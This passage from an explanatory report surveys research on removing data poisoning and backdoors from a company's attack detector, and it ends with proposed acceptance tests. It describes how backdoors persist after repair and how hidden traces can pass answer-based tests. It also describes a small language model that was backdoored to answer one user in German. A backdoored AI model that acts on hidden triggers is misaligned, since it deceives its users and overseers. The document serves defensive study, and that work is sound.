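| Continued training on the clean data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to depart from the original on poisoned data | 84.2% |
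| Continued training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining of the last layers only | 43.3% |

Two other methods reduced the classifier to guessing. Continued training on clean data did well here, but it usually failed against targeted poison. Overall accuracy stayed high even then, so a company that checked nothing else could easily think the repair had worked. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied greatly with the type of attack when the defender knew which examples were poisoned.

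Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. The first is that poison moves a model further than the same number of clean examples would, so undoing it takes more training. The second is that poison also moves the model in directions that clean examples hardly affect. For example, if a model has two internal numbers, and the poison changed the second but the clean data affect only the first, more training on the clean data will never repair the second.

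This may explain why backdoors faded in the experiments by Li, Bhagoji and colleagues but survived here. Their proof that clean updates remove a backdoor assumes that clean data pull the model back in every direction. Their experiments also ran for many updates, while Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed a tenth of the original compute. A company that relies on ordinary updates to remove poison could wait a long time and may be vulnerable until then.

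### Newer repairs

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, look for the missing poison by training a model that is deliberately bad. Their method, HARVEY, works in four steps:

1. Train a model briefly on all the data and select the half that it learns most easily.
2. Train a second model on that half, make it unlearn the rest, and use it to choose a more heavily poisoned subset. Repeat this over several rounds.
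3. Use an earlier version of the second model to rescue clean examples that the latest one has wrongly marked as poison.
4. Discard the remaining suspects and train a new model from scratch.

HARVEY cut the success rate of six attacks on image classifiers to below 2% in the worst case and kept ordinary accuracy high. It doesn't need a list of poisoned examples or any trusted data. But in most tests 10% of the data was poisoned, and the method assumes that models learn poison more easily than clean examples. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) found in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* that models learned some kinds of poison more slowly. Gradual poison that looks much like ordinary traffic might also be hard to detect this way.

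A company that bought its detector may have no training data to clean. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, tackle this case with a small set of new examples that imitate the suspected poison. They train the damaged model on these examples to make the fault worse, then move its internal numbers in the opposite direction:

repaired model = damaged model − α × (worsened model − damaged model).

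If a number is 5 in the damaged model and 7 in the worsened one, the difference is 2, so with α = 1.5 the repaired value is 5 − 1.5 × 2 = 2. For backdoors, α is set to the smallest value that brings the attack's success rate on the imitation examples down to 1% or less. In tests, this method nearly eliminated the backdoors and recovered much of the accuracy lost to random label errors. It depends on a good guess about the poison, so it suits a company that has captured an intruder's trigger better than one that has only noticed a slow decline in its detector's performance.

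Bhattacharjee and colleagues show why a quick edit may not last. They poisoned 1% of a set of photographs, using three kinds of trigger, and gave the defender 10% of the poison. After retraining without the known poison, the attacks still worked 76% to 100% of the time. Editing one layer of the network cut this to 1.5% to 7.8%, but the trigger remained in earlier layers. If the edit was near the output, one training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images restored the attack's success rate to 76% to 100%. If a detector retrains every week and some poison is still undiscovered, its next update could undo such a repair.

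They also offer a way to make deletion exact for simpler models. If the model uses fixed measurements and a linear formula, the training data enter only through sums. With one measurement x and a label y, for example, the model's weight is

w = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x² + λ),

where λ is a constant that keeps the weight small. Subtracting an example's share from both sums gives the same weight as retraining without it. They extended this to models that label their own data, by rechecking the labels that a deletion could change, and matched full retraining in all 2,400 requests they tested. That would suit a simple detector built on connection records, but exact deletion still removes only the examples on the list.

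### Why adding clean data can backfire

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that leaving doubtful examples in place and outnumbering them with clean ones can strengthen a backdoor.

In one experiment, researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They trained a small classifier on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. It learned to classify patched images of 0 to 4 as 7, but did the same for only 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised that figure to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%.

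This probably happened because the classifier could link the label 7 in the poisoned images to either the digits 0 to 4 or the patch. The clean images showed that those digits without the patch were not 7s, so the classifier learned to rely on the patch.

The effect also appeared in language models. One had trained on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model under instructions to answer in German, all in response to requests from a user called Michael. It never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Clarke and colleagues describe the strength of the effect with a simple formula:

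L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n)).

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poison except for the trigger. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists learning from the task and from the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 76% if they closely match the poison, but leaves it at 3% if they are unrelated.

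Clarke and colleagues found that clean data resembling the poison strengthened backdoors, while unrelated clean data mostly did not. A company trying to correct a detector would naturally add correctly labelled traffic that resembles the suspected poison, so it should first remove the suspect examples from the training set. The study used two small language models and one small image classifier, with poison the researchers made themselves, so nobody knows how often this happens in security detectors.

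### Acceptance tests

The company should set its pass marks before it sees the results.

| Test | Pass mark | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set, one kind of attack at a time | No kind does worse than the January model by more than the usual variation between training runs | A kind of attack missing from the set |
| Recent attacks that staff ran themselves | At least 90%, the July model's result | Methods that staff didn't try |
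| The intruder's method in 30 varied forms | All 30 caught | A missed-attack rate of up to about 10% on that method |
| Harmless traffic from machines the company controls | False alarms on no more than 1% of connections | False alarms on unusual customers |
| Brief retraining of a copy on known poison | The attack returns no faster than in clean models | Poison that staff don't know about |
| Three weekly retrainings of a copy on live data | No rise in missed attacks | Damage that builds up more slowly |

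Brief retraining can expose a fault that doesn't show in the model's answers. The staff train a copy of the repaired model, along with copies of several models that never saw the poison, for a few steps on clean examples and a handful of known poisoned ones. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a single step restored the attack in the edited model, while the attack's success rate in a clean model stayed at 1% to 2%. The staff have to delete the copies afterwards so that nobody installs one by mistake.

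Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved that no test of a model's answers can show that it has lost all trace of certain data. Adding the old model's internal features to any model that passes, with weights of zero connecting them to the output, puts the old information in the model without changing any answer. They recommend comparing the model layer by layer with models retrained without the data. This too needs a list of the poisoned data, and it works only if the comparison models are clean.

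Passing a test for one trigger is weak evidence that a model will resist others. Alex and colleagues planted seven backdoors in one image classifier with only a small loss of ordinary accuracy. The best existing defence they tried that did not ruin the classifier's accuracy left three of the attacks working almost perfectly. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that a model can also respond to triggers the attacker never used. Training a model to ignore one of these triggers often failed, and in several tests that trigger still worked more than 95% of the time.

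If the detector sorts attacks into several categories, the staff should check that it both raises an alarm and gives the right category. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) notes that one common unlearning method can redirect a backdoor to a different wrong answer instead of removing it.

After the repaired detector goes into service, the company can keep the January model running beside it for a few months. Connections that the January model flags and the repaired one passes are a good place to look for a remaining gap. If 0.2% of a million weekly connections fall into this group, there are 2,000 to review each week. An analyst who spends two minutes on each can check a random sample of 100 in a little over three hours.
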